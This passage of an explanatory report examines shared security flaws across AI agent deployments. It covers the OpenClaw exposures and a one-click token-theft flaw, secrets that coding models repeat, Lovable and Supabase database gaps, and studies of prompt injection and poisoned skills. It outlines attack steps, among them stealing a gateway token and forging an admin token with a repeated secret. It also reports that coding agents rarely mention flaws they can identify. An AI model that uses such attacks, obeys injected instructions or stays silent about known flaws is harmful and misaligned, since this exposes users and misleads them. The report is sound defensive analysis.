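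The hosting data are consistent with either route. In a sample of 2,500 addresses, Hunt.io found 98.6% on commercial hosting or cloud services, and inferred that most owners had deliberately installed OpenClaw on a server. That is probably true, but a scan would find mostly cloud servers anyway, because home routers normally block incoming connections. Even if thousands of laptops had a bad default, the scan would detect almost none of them.

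SecurityScorecard suspects that people reused insecure deployment templates, because a few hosting companies accounted for so many of the instances. It also tracks YouTube tutorials that recommend insecure settings. Copying either one would be the same kind of copying that spread Sitecore's sample key. But popular hosting companies would have many instances even if every owner had written a configuration from scratch, and SecurityScorecard doesn't name a template or count the instances that came from one.

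The exposure therefore probably came mostly from the container recipes, proxies and server setups around OpenClaw, and less from the program's own default. How much each recipe or tutorial contributed is unknown. Finding out would require comparing the exposed configurations with the cloud images and guides available in January 2026.

### A flaw that didn't need an exposed panel

While scanners were counting open panels, a separate flaw, CVE-2026-25253, also put private installations at risk of a one-click attack.

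1. The attacker prepares a link or web page containing the address of a server that the attacker controls.

2. An OpenClaw owner opens it. The owner's browser connects to that server and sends it the gateway token.

3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the owner's gateway, relax its restrictions on tools and run commands on the computer.

According to GitLab's advisory, the attack works even if the gateway listens only locally, because the victim's browser makes the outgoing connection. A count of exposed panels is a poor guide to how many people were at risk, because it leaves out owners with private installations and includes owners who had already updated.

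The US agency CISA assessed the flaw on 3 February. According to its assessment, recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a demonstration of the attack existed, a successful attack would give total control, and attackers couldn't automate it. Attacks on the open MongoDB databases could be automated, but with this flaw, a criminal could send the link to thousands of people and each of them would still have to open it.

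Hunt.io describes the same CVE as a much worse flaw, in which an address on the gateway returned stored keys to anyone who requested them. This doesn't match the advisory. Hunt.io also said that all 17,500 instances it found were vulnerable but didn't show that they lacked the fix, so its figure is best read as another count of exposed instances.

### How many owners installed the fix

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January. Owners could install the fix three days before the flaw's public entry appeared, which NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) dates to 1 February. Most owners could update more easily than a firm with pasted quickstart code, because they had installed OpenClaw as a package or container and could replace it with a newer one. But each owner had to do this separately. Claw Times notes that OpenClaw had no way to patch a group of installations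 at once.

The two name changes left a rough record of who had updated. The OpenClaw name arrived on the same day as the fix, so a panel with an older title almost certainly lacked it. SecurityScorecard found these titles on the 23,505 active panels:

| Title on the control panel | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clawdbot Control | 9,280 | 39.5% |
| Moltbot Control | 9,048 | 38.5% |
| OpenClaw Control | 5,177 | 22.0% |

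About 18,300 panels, or 78%, were therefore still running old versions around 11 days after the fix. Hunt.io had found 91% under the old names on 3 February. New installations may have contributed as much to the improvement as updates did, since everyone who first installed OpenClaw in February got the fixed version.

SecurityScorecard's summaries give two other percentages that seem to contradict each other. According to Infosecurity Magazine, SecurityScorecard first reported that 63% of deployments were vulnerable and that attackers could run their own code on 12,812 of them. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%.

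The drop from 63% to 35.4% is not evidence of patching. The number of instances flagged as open to remote code execution actually rose, from 12,812 to 15,200. The 35.4% is those 15,200 instances divided by the 42,900 addresses SecurityScorecard had found by the time it updated its report. The same calculation on the first set of numbers gives 45%, or 32% when dividing by instances instead of addresses, so the 63% must cover something broader. It may include every known flaw, but SecurityScorecard doesn't explain it.

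Some owners may also have seen fewer security warnings than others. CyberDesserts found about half of the March instances on the Chinese cloud services Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and suggests that Chinese-language coverage contained less security advice than English-language coverage. It offers no direct evidence of what those owners read.

### The defaults in late 2026

OpenClaw's current guide describes stricter defaults. On an ordinary computer, the gateway still listens only locally. If it detects that it is in a container, it listens on all interfaces unless the operator has chosen an address, but the standard container image doesn't publish a port on the host. Other containers on the same network may still be able to reach the gateway.

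The gateway won't start on a non-local address unless the operator has configured authentication. Setup now generates a token even for a gateway that listens only locally, where previously everyone on the machine was trusted. The gateway also rejects visitors' requests forwarded by a proxy on the same machine unless the operator has listed that proxy as trusted.

One change makes the gateway refuse to start if its token or password is blank or is a placeholder from published examples. This protects people who copy an example without replacing the placeholder, which the obvious placeholders Dewhurst suggested in the Sitecore case would not do. The check can't recognise a weak password that a blogger invented for a tutorial, but a separate audit command warns about any password shorter than 24 characters.

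Many of the riskiest options now have names that begin with "dangerously", much as OX Security proposed for Anthropic's SDKs. The audit command also reports certain insecure settings that an operator has enabled, but its current list includes only one option whose name begins that way.

Anybody who obtains the shared token still has full control of the agent, because the gateway can't limit what a token holder may do. Version 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code and a store for passwords and keys. But ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the sandbox is off by default and that the store doesn't encrypt what it saves.

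The new defaults also protect only people who install a recent version. The 54,000 panels that Censys found in October could include both new installations that show strangers only a login page and Clawdbot servers that nobody has updated since January. The owners' safety depends more on the proportion of each than on the total.

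## Do coding agents spread the same flaws further?

Most owners of exposed OpenClaw agents had installed published software, often with help from published recipes. Many developers now leave that work to a coding agent, which can read, write and run code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily at work.

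Suppose the shoe shop has never seen the vendor's quickstart and asks a coding agent to build a support agent that can look up orders. The van-hire firm makes a similar request and gets much the same code. The two firms then share a design that nobody published, so they can't trace it to a web page, repository or package name.

### Similar requests, similar code

Programs that use random numbers often start from a "seed", a number that makes their results repeatable. Any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to the contest site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did.

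The programs also grew more alike in their variable names and in the code that loads data, but not in their overall approach to the problem. Burtch attributes this to contestants telling the model which method they want and leaving it the details, which converge on common defaults. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change, but contestants were also more likely to use 42 in programs whose comments looked machine-written than in their other programs for the same contest.

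People who copy a quickstart similarly change the name and tone but leave the harness alone. Someone who asks for a support agent will describe the products and the greeting, but probably won't mention how to build a database query or where the administrator's password should come from, so much of the security depends on the model's defaults. Unlike Kaggle contestants, a shoe shop that just wants a working chat page also has no reason to differ from the others.

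Coding models repeat security flaws as well as harmless habits, such as setting a random seed to 42. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compares scripts that three models wrote from identical prompts. Every script for watching a folder could be made to reach files outside it, and every script for collecting web pages could be tricked into contacting addresses it shouldn't. Only three flaws appeared in just one model's scripts, so a firm that switches vendors may get the same flaws again.

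Each model also has its own recurring flaws. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) used six models to generate 1,050 programs, most of them web applications, and ran security scanners on them. For each model, they made a table linking visible features, such as a login form or a file upload, to the flaws the scanners usually found behind them. They then used the tables to predict hidden flaws in new applications from visible features alone.

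For one of the two scanners, the predictions for 69% of the applications included at least one flaw that the scanner had found there, compared with 10% for the same number of random guesses. The tables worked almost as well on kinds of application that Kordonsky and colleagues had left out when building them, which suggests that the flaws come more from the model than from the request. Using another model's table made the predictions worse but not useless, so the models seem to share some of these flaws but not others.

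Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample of the scanner findings by hand and found that 82% of one scanner's and 74% of the other's were genuine insecure patterns, though a scanner finding doesn't prove that an attack would work.

### The secrets that models repeat

*Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes a larger experiment by a researcher at Invicti, a company that sells security scanners. (Vibe coding means describing the software you want and accepting the model's code with little or no review.) The researcher generated 20,656 web applications with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, varying the themes, languages and frameworks and asking for production-ready code. The string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of the applications (5.7%). Several models produced it, but each model also had a characteristic set of secrets. GPT-5's most common was "supersecretjwt".

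The last three letters stand for JSON Web Token, a signed record of who a visitor is and what they may do, which many websites issue when the visitor logs in. The site signs the token with a secret and later accepts any token whose signature matches, much as the Sitecore sites accepted any ViewState made with the right key. In a restaurant-ordering application that GPT-5 wrote, the researcher logged in as a customer, changed the role in his token to "admin", signed it with "supersecretjwt" and opened the administrators' dashboard.

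An attacker could do this without seeing the application's code. Anyone can compile a list of the secrets a model generates most often by asking it to write a few hundred applications, so the list doesn't have to be published anywhere. Sitecore's sample key was in a guide, where the company could find it and warn people.

Many of the applications also came with ready-made logins, such as admin@example.com with the password "password". Invicti thinks these may be worse than the repeated secrets, because an attacker can just log in. The logins resemble the factory passwords that Mirai exploited.

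The researcher generated all of these applications himself and didn't edit the code, so the 5.7% measures how often models repeat a string, not how many live websites use it. Developers may replace the secret before launch. He also counted the string wherever it appeared in an application, so some of the 1,182 applications may not use it to sign anything.

In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got the same random-looking 16-character password 18 times. A proper random generator would almost never repeat one. Irregular also found coding agents writing passwords of this kind into configuration files when the developer hadn't mentioned a password.

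GitGuardian, which searches public code for leaked secrets, built a statistical test for model-generated passwords and applied it to 34 million passwords it had seen on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. GitGuardian's *The bot fingerprint* reports that about 28,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, appeared to come from a model, and concludes that the problem is not widespread. The test used strict thresholds and looked for patterns in random-looking strings, so it would probably miss "supersecretkey". Still, the result is a good reason not to treat Invicti's 5.7% as an estimate for the whole web.

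### Agents that imitate flawed code

A coding agent reads a project's existing code, so its output depends on that code as well as on the model. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents reproduce flaws in existing code by giving them the same task several times and changing only how secure that code was.

| | Web applications | C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a new application in a folder next to finished ones | Fill in a missing passage in a real open-source project |
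| Number of tasks | 96 | 20, each in two versions |
| Does the task depend on the other code? | No | Yes |
| Test of security | Working attacks on the finished application | An input known to trigger the original flaw |
| Insecure code nearby, compared with none | 3.4 points lower | Not tested |
| Secure code nearby, compared with none | 4.4 points higher | Not tested |
| Insecure code nearby, compared with secure | 7.8 points lower | 35.4 points lower |

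The last three rows give the average change, in percentage points, in the share of attempts that passed both the functional checks and the security tests.

In the first setting, up to five finished applications were next to the new one. They were unrelated to it, and the agent could have ignored them. All three agents tested still did worse next to insecure applications, by 2.1 points (Claude Opus 5) to 4.5 points (GLM 5.3), and better next to secure ones.

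For the second setting, Sun and colleagues removed a passage of code from a well-known project that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, a mistake that lets a program read or write outside the memory reserved for it. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary check or left it out. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code included the check and in 42% when it didn't. For each of the other four agents, the gap was at least 25 percentage points.

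Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger here because the agent has to use the surrounding code to complete the task. They also selected flaws that had a similar passage elsewhere in the project, which was true of only 253 of the 804 candidates. They reviewed about 50 of those by hand and drew the 20 tasks from them. The 35.4-point gap therefore measures the effect when a close example exists. The C and C++ tasks had no version without similar code, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from bad examples doing harm and how much from good ones helping.

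The agents imitated particular flaws rather than becoming careless in general. Neighbouring web applications made little difference when their flaws were of a kind that couldn't occur in the new application.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but never removed it. Telling the agents to follow the project's existing style, a normal request on a programming team, widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time beside secure code but only 68% of the time beside insecure code. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of nearby secure code. The agents apparently relied less on existing code in general, not just on the insecure code.

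The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. After three of them had written flawed code, Sun and colleagues asked whether it contained any bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code that way, the agents answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another passage, which had a similar flaw. A model's account of its own output can be wrong, but the controlled comparison points to the same cause.

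The agents rarely warned anyone about the flaws without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its flawed attempts, and three of the five agents never did. Asking for a review after the code is written therefore looks like an easy precaution. However, the researchers asked only agents that had written flawed code, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would report the same kind of bug in sound code.

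*SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, includes an earlier test that found no statistically significant effect from showing models flawed code. Six models from 2024 and 2025 received either a flawed function or its corrected version and then wrote similar code. This result differs little from Sun and colleagues' result for web applications, where the effect was also only a few points. The large effect appeared when an agent had to build on a whole project, while the earlier test used single short functions.

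This matters for firms that have copied a quickstart. Suppose the shoe shop pasted in the order-lookup tool with the SQL injection flaw and now asks a coding agent to add a tool for returns. The agent reads the order-lookup code and may build the new query in the same unsafe way. If it does, the shop has a second flaw that isn't in any published code. If the vendor announces the first flaw and the shop repairs it, the returns tool is still open to attack. Searching for a distinctive fragment of the quickstart's code might not find the second flaw either.

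The same habit would help the shop if the quickstart's query were safe. Sun and colleagues tested one change at a time, so nobody knows how much either effect builds up over years of changes.

### Lovable's missing database rules

Lovable's software turns a written description into a working website, and many of its customers can't program. In early 2025 these sites typically stored their data in a database hosted by the company Supabase, and visitors' browsers sent requests directly to it. The browser used a key that was public by design, so protection depended on row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may see. If a table has no such rules, or has rules that let everyone in, a visitor can edit a request and download the whole table.

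In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding this problem on 20 March 2025 in a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By changing one request, he could read the email addresses of about 500 users. The next day he and a colleague scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase and found that 170 (10.3%) had missing or inadequate rules. The exposed information included names, payment details and keys for other services.

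Palmer's script looked only at home pages, so it may have missed applications that exposed data elsewhere. The showcase also wasn't a random sample of Lovable's customers. Palmer and his colleague worked for Replit, a competitor, but another engineer also found exposed data. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that this engineer needed 47 minutes in April to collect home addresses, personal debts and keys from sites that Lovable recommended.

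Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). But Albergotti reports that Lovable had told users in an April 2025 thread that a site they built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". In the same thread, Lovable acknowledged that a badly configured database could expose data and recommended a human review for sensitive information.

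Lovable, the tool the 170 exposed projects shared, is a more plausible cause of the exposure than 170 separate mistakes, whether or not it is legally responsible. The projects had the same kind of gap, and many of their owners had probably never heard of row-level security. But the scan found no such gap in the other 1,475 projects, although some of those may not have had a database.

Supabase's defaults also contributed. Palmer explains in *CVE-2025-48757* that Supabase switched on row-level security for tables created in its dashboard, but not for tables created with SQL commands. Software usually creates tables with commands, so it missed the safer default. Supabase also made each new table reachable from the web automatically. Supabase's *Breaking change* (2026) explains that this dated from when a person reviewed each change to the database, whereas agents and AI platforms now create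 tables that nobody checks.

Similar exposures have occurred on other platforms. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Base44, Netlify and Replit, Palmer's employer. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, though many of the others were presumably meant to be public.

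### How far a correction reaches

Models are getting better at avoiding some of the oldest flaws. Invicti's researcher found much less SQL injection than he had expected, and the sample Invicti published used parameterised queries, the standard protection. When he checked a few dozen of the most serious scanner warnings by hand, only a handful were real. Kordonsky and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed most of the scanner findings in their audit, but they may have applied a looser test, since code can follow an insecure pattern without being exploitable.

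The security of agent-written code has improved unevenly from a low starting point. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 186 feature requests from real projects. With the best combination of agent and model, which used a model from 2025, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. The tasks were unusually hard to complete securely, because human programmers had originally made a security mistake in every one.

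Password generation has improved too, but the improvement depends on how the request is worded. Irregular found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically made up passwords itself with Claude Opus 4.5 but typically ran a proper random generator with Opus 4.6. When asked to "suggest" a password instead of "generate" one, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 went back to making up passwords.

When a vendor updates a model to stop it from producing a flaw, everyone who uses the new version gets better code from then on, even people who never heard of the flaw. Correcting a tutorial reaches fewer people. A new flaw in the model's code would spread just as quickly as the improvement. In either case, existing applications keep the code they have.

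A platform that hosts its customers' applications can do more than a model vendor because it knows where those applications are. Lovable first responded in April 2025 with a security scan that, according to Palmer, checked only whether a table had any rules. The current version also flags rules that let everyone in. It runs automatically before a customer publishes and takes about 10 to 15 seconds. The customer can usually publish anyway, unless an administrator has blocked publishing with critical problems, and automatic repair is optional. Lovable still tells customers in its documentation that they are responsible for their application's security.

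These checks only partly cover old applications. The database check runs before publishing, so a site launched in early 2025 and left alone since may not get one. Lovable customers can start a check at any time, but only those on Enterprise, its most expensive tier, can schedule regular scans.

Supabase has changed its default in a similar way. Since 30 May 2026 it has been phasing in a setting that blocks web access to new tables in new projects until the developer grants it. It planned to extend this to new tables in existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their access, so the change doesn't close any that Palmer's scan found open.

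Even for new tables, an agent could undo the protection without anyone noticing. When a program tries to read a closed table, the error message includes the command that would open it. Supabase says this lets agents correct themselves. In the published example, the command opens the table to anonymous visitors. Supabase tells developers to add row-level rules at the same time, but the error message omits this advice. MongoDB's release notes on remote connections had the same omission.

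## Does one attack work on every copy?

Firms' deployments stop being identical as soon as somebody adapts them, whether the firms copied a quickstart or got similar code from a coding agent. A flaw in the support agent may survive in all 1,000 copies, but whether one attack works on all of them depends on how similar the copies still are and on what each firm has connected its agent to.

### How much published agent code is copied

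The best measurements of copying cover the tools that agents use. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, compared the code in 7,508 repositories of MCP servers. They gave pairs of repositories two scores from 0 to 100, one for shared vocabulary and one for how much code survived in long unchanged stretches. They left out pairs from the same developer, since developers often reuse their own work, and then read a sample of pairs to see which were copies.

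Only 5% to 6% of the repositories (391 on one measure and 441 on the other) scored 80 or more against another developer's repository. The largest group connected by such scores had 38 repositories. Kim and colleagues call cloning pervasive, which seems too strong for these figures, but the cut-off of 80 probably misses many copies. They read 20 of the 107,481 pairs with vocabulary scores between 40 and 60, and five were copies. If that sample is representative, the range contains about 27,000 copied pairs, compared with roughly 450 above the cut-off. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be as low as half that estimate or nearly double it.

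In contrast, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no two authors whose tools had nearly the same name and description. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry and tried once to start each. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools. Afsar acknowledges that this method would miss copied code with a rewritten description.

The sample was also too small to find small groups of copies. If 38 of 7,508 servers shared a design, a random sample of 195 would contain only one of them on average, with no second copy to match it to. But a design behind 10% of the servers would appear about 20 times. So the result is fairly good evidence that no single design dominates the part of the registry that Afsar sampled, unless people who copy a design routinely rewrite the descriptions.

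Copying is much more common among skills, which are files of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, such as editing spreadsheets. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 public skills and found that 14.6% were redundant exact duplicates and 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill. Accounts that republish other people's work explain some of this, but the share with a close match was still 56.1% without the ten most prolific accounts. *Agent Skills* (2026) found that 46.3% of listed skills had the same name as another, although their contents can differ.

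Similar skills often don't share the same risky code. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills that contained patterns such as hard-coded secrets or SQL injection text and followed 16,587 links to similar skills. Only 16% of the links led to a skill with the same pattern. Many of the 938 appear to be for security testing and contain attack code on purpose, so the 16% isn't quite a rate of shared flaws. The rate was lower, at 8% to 12%, for the three patterns closest to ordinary programming mistakes (hard-coded secrets, command injection and running a user's input as code).

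Tools that do the same job may share no code. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) traced 368,754 directory listings to 124,267 distinct projects, so counting listings overstates the variety about threefold. But they also found 18 separate tools for sending a message through Gmail, in languages including Python, Go, TypeScript and C#. In 41% of the pairs of comparable tools, one was more than 2.5 times as complex as the other, and security warnings were often concentrated in only some of the tools for a given job. A thousand shops with agents that look up orders could therefore be running one design or hundreds.

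### Nobody has counted the running copies

Nobody has measured how many agents in production share a design. These studies count published code, and a published server may have thousands of users or none. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) comes a little closer to measuring actual use. After filtering out most toy projects, it found 33,319 GitHub repositories related to MCP, and 93.7% of them used MCP as a component of something else. Developers have adopted the protocol widely, but the study doesn't show which projects are running or where their designs came from.

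There is even less evidence about prompts and configuration files. *AgentWorm* surveyed 50 configurations of one framework and found that none restricted the agent's commands. This shows that many operators left the same protection off, but not how much else their configurations had in common.

The companies that host the models are in a better position to count the copies. Each copy sends them its system prompt and tool descriptions along with the customer's question, so a company could look for prompts that are based on its own quickstart. Its privacy commitments to customers may limit these searches.

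### Four conditions for a shared failure

An attack on a shared flaw harms a particular copy only if four conditions hold.

1. The copy still has the flaw. The firm may have rewritten the code or installed a fix, though a fix can be incomplete. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, describe a repair to one MCP server that inherited the gaps in another project's code.

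2. The attacker can reach it. Padilla, in *Exposed by Design* (2026), confirmed about 640 active MCP servers on the internet in July 2026, while a Censys estimate from May put the number of MCP-related endpoints above 21,000. A server with no public address may still be within reach if the agent that uses it reads messages from strangers.

3. The agent is connected to something valuable, such as money, private records or an account that other people trust.

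4. Nothing at the firm blocks the attack. A block could be a restricted database account, a spending limit or an employee who has to approve each payment.

Each condition can sharply reduce the number of victims. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 copies still have the flaw, an attacker can reach half of those, half of the reachable copies give access to something valuable, and half of those have no local protection. The attack then works on 100 copies. But the conditions are probably related, because a firm that never changed the flawed code probably never added protections either. If 90% of the 200 copies at the last step are unprotected, the attack works on 180.

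Suppose the quickstart doesn't check that an order belongs to the customer asking about it. Three firms kept this flaw, and all three have public chat pages. An attacker sends each firm messages that quote other customers' order numbers.

| | Bookshop | Van-hire firm | Shoe shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Read orders | Read bookings and send email | Read orders and refund up to $50 |
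| What is valuable | Names and addresses | Copies of driving licences | Money |
| Local protection | The database returns only the logged-in customer's orders | None | Refunds go only to the card that paid |
| Result | No loss | The agent emails strangers' licences to the attacker | The shop refunds orders by mistake, but the attacker gains nothing |

The bookshop is safe because of its database rule. Without it, even a read-only agent would show the attacker other customers' addresses in the chat window. The shoe shop's card rule makes theft pointless, but somebody who only wanted to cause trouble could still trigger hundreds of refunds, because the $50 limit applies to each refund and not to the total.

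An attacker can't easily tell from outside which of the three firms has a useful weakness, but this gives the firms little protection because a script can try all three with almost no effort.

### The same attacks on three harnesses

Copies may also end up with different models or harnesses. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by running the same 128 cases on three harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot). Each case pairs an ordinary task with a malicious instruction in something the agent handles during the task, such as a setup guide, a web page or a stored note. The agents worked in sandboxes with imitation services, so no attack could affect real money or accounts.

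The cases cover six phases of running an agent: configuring it, adding extensions, everyday operation, storing memories, taking consequential actions such as payments, and recovering from an incident. Four models ran on all three harnesses, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only on OpenClaw, for a total of 14 configurations. Each configuration attempted every case three times. Depending on the configuration, the attack succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, and the agents completed the user's task in 75.0% to 97.6%.

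These are the rates of attack success for the four models that ran on every harness:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| Average | 55.2% | 42.4% | 33.0% |

Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each attack had succeeded. It agreed with automatic checks in 89.7% of a sample of 360 runs, so small differences in the table may not mean much, though large ones are hard to explain as judging errors. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses give the model different information about where a text came from and what the user has authorised.

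Attack success varied even more between models than between harnesses in this test. Averaged over the three harnesses, it ranged from 24% for MiniMax M3 to 67% for Kimi K2.6. The best harness also depended on the model, since MiniMax M3 did best on Hermes and the other three on Nanobot. If the shoe shop and the van-hire firm share a harness but use different models, the same attack could therefore have quite different chances of success.

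For firms that share both, an average success rate of 55% could mean that about half the attacks always work, or that every attack works about half the time. In the first case, an attacker who finds an attack that works can expect it to work on every copy. In the second, each attempt would fail on some copies by chance, but an attacker who can keep trying would eventually get through.

The test also shows that a model's own caution is unreliable local protection. On OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 pointed out a specific risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack still succeeded in 31.2%, including at least some in which the agent recognised the danger.

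### Does a shared weak point mean shared ancestry?

On all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often in the configuration phase. *HarnessRisk* compared how the harnesses behaved and not where their code came from, so it doesn't show whether they inherited this weakness from one another or from a common source.

Other explanations are also plausible. Setting up an agent involves changing passwords, permissions and network settings, so a malicious change looks much like the work the user asked for, and every team that builds a harness faces this problem. The same four models made the decisions on each harness, so a weakness in the models would appear on all three. The 22 configuration cases may also contain more effective attacks than the cases for other phases. Outside configuration, the harnesses had different weak points. OpenClaw remained vulnerable when adding extensions and taking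 consequential actions, while Nanobot had more trouble with memory.

Separate teams can make the same mistake. Eykholt and colleagues tested a proprietary assistant that fixes bugs in GitHub repositories. Its developers had restricted it to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could run others. OX Security found the same weakness in Flowise's list. The proprietary systems had weaknesses similar to those of open-source agents despite stricter development and review. These mistakes may not have been independent, since some proprietary systems start from open-source code, and the assistant's tools for browsing files resembled those of an open-source agent.

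Sharing a broad type of weakness is especially poor evidence of copying. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) used automated code analysis to find at least one known type of weakness in 86% of 222 open-source MCP servers. Shi and colleagues collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers, and in 81% of them untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. Programmers have made mistakes like these for decades without copying from one another. A detail that two teams would be unlikely to invent separately, such as Sitecore's sample key or the same misspelt comment, is much stronger evidence.

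If two firms inherited a flaw from the same quickstart, an attack on one will often work unchanged on the other, and a single warning can describe the repair for both. If their developers made similar mistakes independently, the attacker has to adapt the attack and each firm needs its own fix. MCP may make adapting the attack easier, because a standard interface helps attackers write attacks that work on many servers, as Shi and colleagues point out. Of the 195 servers that Afsar started, 192 negotiated the same version of the protocol.

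### Prompt injections written for another model

A prompt injection that works on the shoe shop's agent may well work on the van-hire firm's if both use the same model, even though the agents do different jobs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that injections tuned on a range of tasks also worked on new tasks and in new domains. But injections tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5.

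Some attacks carry over between large models and others don't. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models available in 2025. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios. But the organisers published 95 attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model and didn't work on any of the closed models (those not released for download).

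Running a different model may therefore protect a firm from an attack, but the firm can't count on that. The competition may make attacks look easier to transfer than they are, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

Fixed injections seem to be getting less effective against newer models. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a standard fixed injection never succeeded against two GPT-5.6 models. Models trained to write injections did succeed, including on tasks they hadn't trained on. An attacker with such a model can have it write a new message for each of the 1,000 copies, so no single message has to work on all of them.

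Malicious skills carry over between models more reliably. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that poisoned skills developed on one model succeeded 79% to 97% of the time on a different one. The tests used only cases that had passed a screening on the original model, which may have raised the rates. Still, high rates are plausible, because an agent loads a skill to follow its instructions, whereas it is supposed to treat a customer's email as information.

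These experiments used test agents, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against real copies of one quickstart. Real copies also differ in their tools and local protections, and an injection that fools the model still does no harm if the harness blocks the action.

### Failures without an attacker

A shared flaw can cause trouble even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the support-agent quickstart, like the code in Anthropic's tutorial, runs only the last tool request in any reply. Hardly anyone notices as long as the model rarely makes two requests at once. Then the vendor releases a new version that often does. A customer asks for refunds on two orders and gets one, and the same thing happens at every firm that uses the new version. None of the firms has changed anything, and each sees only its own complaints.

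An accident like this can happen without an attacker, so it can affect even firms that are hard to break into or have nothing worth stealing. Local protections still help. The shoe shop's harness, for example, could compare the number of requests with the number of results and, if they differed, stop and report an error instead of leaving the job half done. Firms using a different model might avoid this failure, although different models make some of the same mistakes.

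Whether all the copies fail together depends on when the trigger reaches each one. If the trigger is a model update, firms whose code always uses the latest version get it on the day of release, while firms that specify a fixed version get it later, when they upgrade or the vendor retires the old one.

Unusual inputs can reach all the copies at once or at different times. If the order-lookup tool has an SQL injection flaw, a customer called O'Brien may break it by accident, because an apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL. Every copy has this flaw, but customers with such names turn up on different days. If the flaw is in how the code handles 29 February, the date will trigger it in every copy at once.

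The tools that agents depend on also change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined 515 MCP servers with 9,273 versions in total, an average of 18 each. If an agent's configuration names a server without a version number, the agent may restart with a new release in which a tool has a different name or returns its results in a different form.

Servers can also disappear. Afsar cites Padilla's finding that 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing MCP servers vanished within three days, between one measurement and the next. As with a hosted model, copies lose a tool together only if they all depend on the same server. These figures measure how unstable the shared parts are, but not how often a change has broken many copies of one agent.

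Failures that stop the agent are the easiest to deal with, because customers complain and somebody investigates. An update that made every copy refund slightly too much could go unnoticed for much longer. Each firm would see only a small rise in its own refunds and would have no reason to compare figures with the other 999.

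## Is it better to vary the design or to fix it at the source?

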